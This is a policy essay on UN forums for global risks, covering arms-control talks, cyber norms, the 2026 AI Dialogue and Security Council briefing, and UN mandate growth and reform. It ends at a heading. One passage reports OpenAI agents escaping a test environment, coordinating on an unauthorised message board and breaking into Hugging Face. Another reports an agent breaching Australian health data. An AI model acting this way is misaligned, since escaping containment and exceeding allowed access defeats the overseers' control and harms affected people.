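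The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the danger of nuclear weapons spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that states that ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater willingness of states with no interest in the bomb to sign. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin gives much of the credit to the United States, which offered allies protection and threatened or pressed those that tried to build their own weapons.

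Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, they measured the effect of a treaty with inspectors, not the effect of the talks that led to it. How much the committee's talks contributed is a matter of judgement. India sat on the committee throughout, but it rejected the treaty as unfair and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### An accident that a government denied

The committee admitted more members and took a new name in 1969. It then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, but within two years of signing, it set up a secret programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

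In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following March, members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva to review it, and the United States asked about the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Moscow maintained that explanation until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

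Sverdlovsk is close to the kind of case a forum on global risks would be meant to handle. A dangerous laboratory had an accident, the rival governments met within a year, and one asked the other what had happened. The Soviet Union lied because the truth would have exposed a programme it had promised not to have. No treaty bans AI, and a government that runs a legal laboratory has less to hide, which is some reason to expect more honesty about AI accidents. But a government might still conceal one to protect military secrets or a company's share price.

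In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are voluntary, and in most years since, fewer than half of the members have sent one. Nobody checks the reports, so they are better evidence of participation than of safety.

The Geneva committee still meets as the Conference on Disarmament, which now has 65 members. It completed the text of a ban on chemical weapons in 1992 and negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests until 1996. It has not produced a treaty since, because it acts by consensus, which lets any member block work on a subject. Pakistan has blocked negotiations on material for nuclear bombs for years. The United States, Russia and China have attended throughout, so attendance by all the rivals is very weak evidence of results.

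### Two rival sets of talks on cyber security

Russia first brought cyber security to the General Assembly in 1998. For two decades small groups of government experts did the main work, and in 2015 one of these groups agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One was that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply. The next group broke up in 2017 in a dispute over how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyberattacks.

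In late 2018 the United States and Russia each persuaded the Assembly to start a new process. The American one was another group of 25 experts, approved by 138 votes to 12. Russia's was a working group open to every member state, approved by 119 votes to 46. Russia wanted the talks to lead to a treaty. The United States thought existing law was adequate and suspected that a treaty would help governments control what their citizens read online.

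Two competing processes each agreed on a report in the spring of 2021, and the reports were consistent with each other. Russia and the United States then jointly sponsored a single resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. A second open working group had just begun when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It still adopted a report by consensus in each of the next three years, under its Singaporean chair, Burhan Gafoor. In July 2025 it agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, with regular meetings of all members, smaller groups on particular problems and periodic reviews.

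The UN setting mattered because Russia and the Western powers would probably not have created a joint body anywhere else in 2025. Russia had lost its seat in the G8, and most Western governments had cut other contacts with it. Universal membership also gave smaller states a reason to push for compromise, since they did not want to staff two sets of meetings and many wanted help protecting their own networks.

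Any effect on the rivals' cyberattacks against each other is much harder to find. On 23 December 2015, the Assembly passed a resolution calling on states to follow the 2015 norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, in the first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An hour before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. American agencies have also accused Chinese hackers of breaking into American power, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a war, which Beijing denies.

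In a bilateral agreement in September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The American security firm FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), counted break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China, and found a sharp fall. But the decline started about a year before the agreement, so Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military or American threats of sanctions may have contributed more than the promise did. No comparable count seems to link the UN norms to a change in attacks.

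### A directory of people to call

The second working group's most practical product was a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each government can list a diplomat and a technical expert for others to contact about a serious cyber incident. UN staff keep the list and send test messages to check that somebody replies.

If the directory works, a government hit by a blackout can ask technical staff in the country it suspects for help before deciding whether to retaliate. Membership is voluntary, however, and both governments have to take part. More than a hundred had named contacts by mid-2025. With 110 of the 193 UN members listed, only about a third of all possible pairs of states could use the directory to reach each other. Wide membership matters more to a small state trying to trace an attack through unfamiliar countries than to a few great powers.

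Little is known about how governments use the directory. Test messages can confirm that an address works, but not that the official who answers will tell the truth. There is no well-known case of a message through the directory calming a dispute between rivals. This is only weak evidence against the directory, because a government that resolved an incident quietly would have little reason to announce it.

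In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to send urgent cyber messages through the centres they already used for notices about nuclear missiles. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia against interfering with the coming presidential election. Russian agents had already stolen and published Democratic Party emails, but investigators later found no evidence that they altered votes. The warning may have helped, or Russia may never have planned to change the count.

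### The Global Dialogue on AI

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to make rules, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) described it beforehand as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice.

Sources disagree on how many people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from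 over 100 countries, a figure it attributes to a talk by the co-chairs. Some counts may include people who registered for other AI meetings in Geneva that week. By any of these counts, the meeting was too large for one government to tell another about an accident in confidence.

Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, talked about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe the US participation as working-level. That was enough for Washington to hear other views and put its own on record. It would probably have sent someone with more authority if it had expected to make a deal.

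The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. In these, only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first. This is unsurprising, because most UN members have no advanced AI laboratories and fear being left behind more than losing control of a system they do not own. But it suggests that a forum in which every government helps to set the agenda may spend much of its time on access to technology. Capacity-building can also improve safety. For example, a health ministry with its own specialists is more likely to notice that a foreign AI agent has entered its database.

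The co-chairs' summary has the same emphasis. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists "four areas of emerging convergence", beginning with AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. CADE also lists human rights, child protection and wider international cooperation among the summary's themes. These are the co-chairs' conclusions about a two-day discussion and do not bind any government. By November, members were already voting against one another over a text on the Dialogue.

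*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, finds more promise in a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a proposal from the meeting to connect the many existing initiatives on AI. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting incidents. Chatham House thinks states could do this technical work despite their rivalry. It also says the approach cannot constrain the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to everyone else. A common reporting form would help Kenya and Brazil, for example, compare incidents involving an American AI system.

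At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for poorer countries to shape how the world governs AI, while others found it abstract. People at a later session held by the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, asked for more openness about who sets the agenda and how the organisers use the submissions.

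The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised one after that. The UN's scientific panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the two sessions. Delegates who meet once a year can compare standards, but they meet too rarely to deal with a new danger that spreads in days.

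### What the scientific panel reported

A shared description of the facts could help rivals even if they never agree on policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report a few days before the Geneva meeting. The panel's members include nationals of Iran and Israel, which had recently been at war.

The report warns that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time it is clear. According to Tanner and colleagues, it estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If these figures are right, two governments have jurisdiction over about 90% of that capacity, and the other 191 have to rely on what those two disclose.

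The panel had little choice about leaving out recommendations because, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The preliminary report of the independent international scientific panel on AI*, its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report contains no advice on how to respond to its findings, so a government can accept that control methods lag behind AI's abilities and still decide to build faster. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a partial precedent. It has summarised research since 1988 under a similar rule and gave negotiators agreed facts to work from, but emissions kept rising for decades.

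The panel has since moved closer to reporting on particular incidents. In September it published a brief on AI agents that covered the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from its testing environment, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into the platform. The brief gave all governments, including those that distrust American sources, the same account of a serious accident. But Hugging Face had itself disclosed the attack, and the panel has no power to enter a laboratory to find one that a company wants to hide. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

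### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate that autumn, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University.

In his speech on 22 September, President Donald Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he dismissed warnings of disaster and described competition with China as a race that America must win. He did say that the government would monitor AI. The same day, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to be more open with one another and repeated his call for a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General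 Assembly* (2026).

The Security Council took up the subject the next day. It had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, chose the topic, arguing that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to get, and so falls within the Council's responsibility for peace. A European diplomat gave another reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, asking whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war.

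Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council. Several of their requests were for work that a forum could do. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted quick, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other about weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for stronger standards for disclosing incidents.

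In dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic goes further by suggesting narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better ways to evaluate models and common standards for testing them. States could discuss these proposals in a forum, but they would need more than a forum to enforce a ban. The companies also have their own interests in the outcome, since common standards could hold back a competitor and an international process might postpone stricter laws at home.

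Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American reply. He said his government supported diplomacy on new technology and that rapid progress was no reason to pause it or "constrain it with new global governance structures". International dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", he added, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In his view, national legislatures should make the rules for their own people.

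On its face this leaves room for a forum, since Kratsios objected only to what dialogue might become. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, drew a similar distinction in June. He spoke of coordinating responses to certain security threats, though the conversations he described were with allies. But there is some basis for the fear that talks will lead to more than talk. The Geneva committee's talks did lead to treaties with obligations, and Guterres wants the UN's AI work to lead to oversight. An American government that rejects those outcomes may refuse to discuss a subject at the UN even when it would gain from the discussion.

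China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued almost the reverse. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue digital hegemony and of forming cliques to keep Chinese technology out. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", asked for more cooperation and open-source development, and invited countries to join China's own governance initiative. China thus favours a larger UN role, but much of what it asked for in the Council concerned access to technology and American trade policy. It did not offer to report accidents in Chinese laboratories, which would have made its commitment to safety talks easier to judge.

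Other members disagreed about how far countries should cooperate. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's work when the United Kingdom chairs it in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*. Even a strong supporter of international standards therefore planned to pursue them in a smaller group. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to take place between governments and work by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Those terms would let Russia veto any conclusions and would exclude the companies, which know most about accidents.

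The meeting was a briefing, and press accounts mention no agreed text. It also cannot have been the source of the US–China channel for AI incidents, because Washington had proposed the channel three days earlier. The two governments do not yet seem to want to warn each other through the UN.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the Dialogue, the panel or the Council meeting has made an AI accident, or a conflict over one, less likely. It is early to expect such a measure. The simplest one would require a common definition of an incident, which Bengio asked for. Governments could then record how many serious incidents crossed a border, how many hours passed before the affected country knew, and who told it. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had breached his country's health data. If the UN's talks were working,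 other governments would learn of more such incidents through official notices, and sooner.

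## Why UN bodies multiply

Anyone who wants a small UN forum on global risks has to explain why it would stay small, because large UN offices usually develop in stages. Governments hold a meeting, then pass a resolution asking the Secretary-General to report on its results. Officials need time and colleagues to write the report, which ends with proposals for further work. Governments adopt some of these proposals, and the next resolution asks for another report. Governments set no end date for the work, and after a few rounds the officials have a budget line and a title, even though no government voted to found an office.

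Water policy has gone through several of these steps. The UN held its first water conference in Argentina in 1977 and its next in New York in 2023. Guterres then appointed a special envoy for water. On 23 November 2026 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to hold a conference every three years from 2031, in addition to those already planned for 2026 and 2028, according to The National's *UN water summit to be held every three years* (2026). The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to coordinate support from UN agencies and to report at least six months before the 2031 conference. The money is to come from outside the regular budget, largely from voluntary contributions, so governments could support the series without committing to pay for it. Kazakhstan has also proposed an International Water Organization under the UN, according to the Kazakh news agency Kazinform.

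There are good reasons for all of this. About 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, and 46 years was a long time to wait between conferences. Most UN bodies begin with equally good reasons, which is why governments find it hard to refuse them one at a time.

### Who gains from a new body

Diplomats who sponsor a resolution want a visible result from months of negotiation, and a new conference or panel is more visible than better use of an old one. The United Arab Emirates and Senegal led the water resolution and are hosting the December 2026 conference. An Emirati minister called the vote "a historic step forward".

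Rivalry also leads governments to create new bodies. A government that dislikes how an existing body works can start another that it expects to steer, as the United States and Russia did with their separate talks on cyber security.

In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson showed that staff of existing international organisations often help design new ones. They know the subject, can supply a draft, and usually stay in their jobs longer than the diplomats they negotiate with. Johnson argued that they use these advantages to protect the new body from governments, for example by giving states fewer vetoes over its work or less control over its money. One body that grew out of existing organisations is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 and still sponsor.

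Governments may invite officials to help design a body when they already want it to be independent, so the officials may not be the only cause of its independence. Johnson's work still gives supporters of a forum without authority reason for caution, because the officials who draft the forum's rules may want it to have authority.

Once a body exists, few people have a reason to close it. If a committee costs $2 million a year, closing it would save $20,000 a year for a state that pays 1% of the budget and $440,000 for the United States, which pays 22%. A diplomat can ignore the committee without any effort, but proposing to close it means arguing with its sponsors, its staff and perhaps its host country, who all care more about the committee than the diplomat does about the saving.

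Many organisations therefore survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined a sample of international economic organisations. She classed about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract good staff and let them act on their own were more likely to be alive. Because she studied economic organisations, many of them regional, the shares may differ for UN committees.

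Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the international organisations founded since 1815 no longer existed. Governments can close a body if they are determined to, but they are seldom that determined about a small committee.

### What the Secretariat counted

In August 2025 the Secretariat published a count of the tasks that governments have given it. These are the main figures in the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025):

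| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946 | over 40,000 |
| Mandates that the Secretariat's current budgets cite | nearly 4,000 |
| Share of those with no instructions for review or ending | over 85% |
| Committees and other forums the Secretariat serves | over 240 |
| Meetings in 2024 | 27,000 |
| Secretariat reports in 2024 | over 1,100 |
| Direct cost of meetings and reports in 2024 | over $360 million |

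UN bodies hold an average of more than 100 meetings per working day. The direct cost, which covers work such as editing and translation, is more than a tenth of the regular budget, excluding the time officials spend on research and drafting.

Over about a decade, governments created more than 60 committees and forums and discontinued more than 50, for a net gain of eight, or only about 3%. But at five closures a year among 240 bodies, the average one would last nearly fifty years.

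The work has grown faster than the number of bodies. The Secretariat published nearly 20% more reports in 2024 than in 1990, and the average report is 40% longer than in 2005. Reports to the main organs now average about 11,300 words. Reading 1,100 reports of that length would take a delegate more than 100 working days, at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Nearly 65% of the 2024 reports were downloaded fewer than 2,000 times each, although that may be enough for a report that matters to a handful of negotiators.

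Much of this work is repetitive. More than 30% of the subjects of Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still the subjects of resolutions in 2024. The Assembly discusses 215 agenda items every year, and about one in five led to no resolution or decision in 2024. An early edition of the review, the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*, compares more than 420 recurring resolutions passed since 2010. More than half shared over 80% of their text with the previous version. It sorts about 1,000 of the 2024 reports by frequency, and nearly half appear at least once a year.

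Governments often add tasks without knowing what they have already asked for. More than 20 intergovernmental bodies can give the UN system mandates, and only a few registers compile them. Since 1990, an average of about 20 subjects a year have appeared in resolutions of both the Assembly and either the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. About half of the development mandates in the Secretariat's budget appear under more than one department or office, as do about a third of those on peace and security. Around 50 citations refer to mandates that seem to be finished, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which expired in 2015.

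They also add tasks without funding them. In 2024 more than 15% of Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", a phrase over four times as common as in 2000. This is one source of what Belhaj calls "mission inflation".

A simple model shows how much the missing end dates matter. Suppose governments create ten new tasks a year and 2% of existing tasks lapse each year. The total rises until it reaches 500, when ten tasks lapse for every ten created. If each task instead has a five-year limit and governments renew half of those that come up, the average task lasts ten years and the total settles at 100. But if they renew nine out of ten, the average task lasts fifty years and the total is 500 again. The Secretariat describes a "tendency to renew mandates as the default", so an expiry date achieves little unless somebody has to argue for renewal.

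The United Nations review begins by calling mandates the property and responsibility of member states. That is legally correct, but also convenient for the officials who wrote the review, because it omits the role that Johnson found officials playing. They do admit one failing of their own, that the Secretary-General has seldom used the power to propose that the Assembly end particular reports and other outputs.

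### The review that failed

Governments have tried to cut back the UN's tasks since at least 1954. At a summit in 2005, they called for a review of every mandate more than five years old. Kofi Annan's staff produced a list the next year and identified four problems: too many reports, overlap between organs, duplication in the structure that carries out the work, and too little money for the tasks. The Secretariat now says the review did not produce the intended results and all four problems have grown worse.

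According to one account, the method of review was at fault because governments took up the UN's mandates one by one. Kofi Annan's staff had found about 9,000. Even at an hour each, delegates working six hours a day, 250 days a year, would have needed six years to get through them.

But a faster procedure might have failed too. Many developing countries suspected that the United States and other rich countries wanted to cut development work and mandates on the Palestinians. Governments also argued over which mandates the review should cover and who would keep any savings. Every mandate had a sponsor who could object, and delegates worked largely by consensus. The 2025 review avoids this quarrel by not judging the merits of any mandate. That makes it easier for governments to accept, but they will still have to decide which tasks to drop.

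### UN80 so far

Guterres's UN80 programme has three workstreams. The Secretariat looks for savings in its own work, governments review how they create and end mandates, and both consider changes to the structure of the wider UN system, including mergers. The *UN80 Initiative Progress Report*, which Guterres published in May 2026, divides the programme into 31 work packages. About 12 were under way, 11 were ready or nearly ready for a decision, and 8 needed more design.

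Guterres also promised 39 documents to help governments decide, made up of 19 formal reports and 20 shorter briefs. That is a lot for a programme meant to reduce paperwork, although governments do need information before they merge an agency. By 4 November the United Nations had listed ten of the briefs on its website.

The firmest decision so far is the Assembly's cut to the Secretariat for 2026, which reduced its resources by more than 9% and its posts by 21%, according to the progress report, though earlier accounts put the staffing cut at nearly 19%. Guterres has since put the loss at 3,116 regular-budget posts and proposed cutting another $40.8 million, or 1.2%, in 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). He warned that efficiency could not make up for unstable finances, which are partly due to members' unpaid contributions.

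In 2026 the Assembly also adopted resolution 80/251 on mandates. Officials are building a searchable register, writing model clauses for review and retirement, and designing shorter formats for reports. Secretariat departments have cut the number of mandates they cite in their 2027 plans by an average of 30%. This simplifies the budget documents, but mandates that no department cites still exist. Guterres calls the resolution a means to an end and says the test is whether governments use it.

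The Assembly approved the first merger on 3 September 2026. It folds the UN System Staff College, which trains UN employees, into the UN Institute for Training and Research, which mainly trains diplomats and officials from member states. The vote was 132 to 4, with one abstention, according to Kazinform. Russia's request for a postponement had failed by 60 votes to seven, with 47 abstentions. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) puts the expected savings at up to $7 million. The combined body will be called the United Nations Institute for Capability and Learning Innovation from 1 January 2027. It will have its headquarters in Geneva and keep the existing sites in Turin, Bonn, Hiroshima, Madrid and New York, according to AZERTAC's *UN General Assembly backs creation of new learning institute under UN80 reforms*, so even the easiest merger closes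 none of those offices for now.

The larger mergers are harder. Guterres wants to combine UN Women, which works for gender equality, with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health and population. An official assessment in April found that the two had distinct mandates and little overlap in their work. It still found a merger technically sound if governments protected both mandates and the funding, and estimated savings of $32 million to $38 million a year (Cullinan, 2026, *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*). That is less than 2% of the about $2.2 billion the two bodies spent in 2024.

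The boards of UN Women and UNFPA commissioned a separate study, which found that the two could save significantly by working more closely without merging. It warned of transition costs and disruption. More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals have asked Guterres to withdraw the merger plan. The financial case is weak on the published figures, so supporters have to rely on the hope that one larger body would have more influence.

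As of September, governments had not decided whether to approve this merger or another between the UN Development Programme and UNOPS, the UN's project-services office. Guterres told the Assembly that month that UN80 had moved on to decisions and implementation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026). But his successor may have other priorities.

Guterres invited governments to suggest further mergers or closures, but by May none had formally done so. Mail & Guardian's opinion article *The UN wants reform* (2026) says governments agree that the UN must adapt but disagree about what reform is for and who should pay for it. According to the article, President Trump claimed credit in September for sweeping reform through budget and staff cuts, but offered no comparable plan for the UN's mandates or finances. Such cuts leave fewer officials to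 do the same tasks, so they do more of them badly.

### Has the budget tripled?

American officials have argued that the UN's budget has tripled in about 25 years without bringing more peace. The UN has no single budget, so whether it has tripled depends on which budget they mean.

The regular budget pays for the Secretariat, its meetings and its political missions. It rose from about $1.27 billion a year in 2000 and 2001 to about $3.72 billion in 2025. American consumer prices rose by almost 90% over the same period, so the budget grew by a little under 60% after inflation, before the cuts of 2026. Part of the increase paid for political missions in places such as Afghanistan and Iraq, which the Security Council authorised with American votes.

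Peacekeeping has its own budget, which rises and falls with the number of missions. It was roughly $2.5 billion in 2000–01, more than $8 billion at its peak in 2015–16, and about $5.4 billion in 2025–26. It has about doubled in cash terms since 2000 but has changed little after inflation. The United Nations progress report says the budget is falling by more than $650 million in 2026–27.

Voluntary contributions made up about 80% of the whole UN system's funds in 2023, and the regular budget about 5%. The system's total revenue rose from about $40 billion in 2010 to about $74 billion in 2022, or by nearly 40% after inflation, and has since fallen. The United States was the largest donor for most of that time. Donors chose to give the voluntary money, mostly for emergency relief and development, so the rise in revenue is poor evidence that the bureaucracy grew against their wishes.

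The claim of tripling is nearly right for the regular budget before adjusting for inflation, but wrong for the regular budget after adjusting for inflation and for peacekeeping.

The second half of the claim is true as a description. There were more than 60 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, compared with about 40 in 2000. But most of the regular budget pays for work other than stopping wars, and governments send more missions when there are more wars to stop. Conflicts have also increased since 2015 while peacekeeping has shrunk, so one could use the same kind of comparison to argue that spending less causes war. Better evidence comes from studies that compare similar conflicts with and without peacekeepers. Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Virginia Page Fortna reviewed these in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021) and concluded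 that missions reduce killing, help keep wars from spreading and make peace last longer. This supports spending on peacekeepers but has little bearing on whether the UN needs 1,100 reports a year.

### AI since 2023

The UN's digital office grew in almost the way described at the start of this section. In 2018 Guterres appointed a temporary panel on digital cooperation. It reported in 2019, and in 2020 he published a plan of action that included a technology envoy. The envoy's small office opened in 2021. On 1 January 2025 it became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, a regular part of the Secretariat.

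The main UN bodies and processes on AI that officials and governments have created or proposed since 2023 are:

| Year | Body or process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | High-level Advisory Body on AI | Finished its work in September 2024 |
| 2024 | UNESCO's observatory on AI ethics and governance | Running |
| 2024 | Global fund for AI, to help poorer countries | Proposed |
| 2025 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Running |
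| 2025 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | First full report due in 2027 |
| 2025 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Second session due in May 2027 |
| 2025 | Exchanges in Geneva on military AI | Approved by the Assembly for 2026 |
| 2026 | Guterres's framework with independent oversight | Proposed |

The advisory body closed on schedule, but its final report recommended seven new arrangements: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework, and an AI office in the Secretariat. The panel and the dialogue now exist, and the digital office does much of what the advisers wanted from an AI office. The end date kept the advisory body from becoming permanent, but the advisers still proposed permanent successors. They also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet.

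Rivalry between the United States and China also contributed. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Both passed by consensus. Neither founded a body, but each power now had a text to cite, and the UN had two sets of requests to follow up.

Most of these bodies are small (the panel has 40 members), but their subjects overlap. A government that wanted to discuss an AI accident at the UN could reasonably take it to the Dialogue, the panel, the digital office or the Security Council, and none of them is clearly responsible for it.

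### What can be said for growth

Governments requested nearly all of these tasks. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and most of the newer members were colonies when it began. They wanted help with health, farming and trade, which the founders had given less attention than war. Other tasks, such as work on cyberattacks and AI, deal with problems that did not exist in 1945. If the UN had kept to its original tasks, it would be smaller but of little use to most of its members.

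Repetition can also be useful, because diplomats who discuss the same subject each year may slowly shift what governments regard as acceptable, even when the text barely changes. Five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the General Assembly's debates on the spread of nuclear weapons might have looked like a waste of money.

Some overlap between UN bodies protects against the failure of any one of them. Martin Landau, an American political scientist, argued in 1969 that public bodies need duplication for the same reason that engineers fit spare parts. If one UN office misses 20% of dangerous outbreaks, and a second office independently misses 20%, together they miss 4%. A third such office would reduce that to 0.8%. The second office catches 16 more outbreaks in every hundred, and the third catches about three more at the same cost. The extra offices add nothing if all three rely on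 reports from the same health ministry, because they will miss the same outbreaks.

Opponents of merging UN Women with UNFPA make a political version of this argument. They say the merger would create "one larger, more exposed target", according to Cullinan. A government that dislikes reproductive-health work can now stop funding UNFPA without cutting UN Women's budget, but after a merger it might cut both. The danger is real, because the United States ordered its withdrawal from UNFPA in January 2026. Keeping the agencies separate means paying for two headquarters and two sets of managers, but the protection may be worth the $32 million to $38 million a year.

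The insurance argument cannot justify as much overlap as the UN has. According to the United Nations progress report, more than 20 UN entities are active in the average country where the UN works, and in most countries three or four of them account for about two-thirds of the spending. Some of the others have skills that the big ones lack, but few are there as backups, and a health ministry with a small staff has to work out which of them to call.

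## How a forum could run without a new agency

A forum on global risks needs people to invite delegates, book rooms and record what each meeting concluded. This work doesn't require an agency with its own treaty and headquarters, but it does require staff time and money. The UN has tried at least two ways of keeping such a body small. Its committee on atomic radiation has worked since 1955 with a handful of staff. The AI panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, have no staff of their own.

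### The atomic radiation committee

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. India called for a halt to testing. The United States and Britain preferred a scientific study, and in December 1955 the General Assembly voted unanimously to create the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Its fifteen members included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then. The committee was to collect measurements of radiation, assess the harm it does to people and the environment, and report to the Assembly, but it had no power over the tests.

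The historian Néstor Herran sees the committee's creation as a Western attempt to calm public fear of fallout. In 1958 the Soviet Union wanted the first report to call for an immediate end to tests, and the majority refused. But the report listed an end to contamination from nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health.

The committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 gave American and Soviet officials a common account of the danger, and the committee says they laid the scientific grounds for the treaty of 1963, which banned the tests that spread the most fallout. But public protest and the Cuban crisis probably did more to change the two governments' minds. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, three years after the first report, and the United States soon followed. The committee also had an advantage that a forum on AI accidents would lack. Fallout lands on other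 countries, so Sweden or Japan could measure it at home without asking the government that had set off the bomb.

The committee now has 31 member states, which normally meet once a year. Its secretariat in Vienna has four professional and four support posts, according to OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), a report by the UN's internal auditors. The regular budget for these posts was $1,022,400 in 2024 and $1,193,800 in 2025. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted the secretariat since 1976. In 2018 the secretariat had only two professional posts, according to the United Nations' *Effects of atomic radiation* (2018), so it has grown, though slowly for a body of its age.

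A staff this small has little spare capacity. The Secretariat froze hiring in March 2025, and a year later four of the eight posts were vacant, including the head's. UNEP had been paying two temporary staff from a trust fund of voluntary contributions, but the fund shrank from $345,064 at the start of 2024 to $3,651 by the end of March 2026, and both lost their jobs. The committee's May 2026 session was postponed, and four of its studies have run one or two years late.

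### Resolution 79/325

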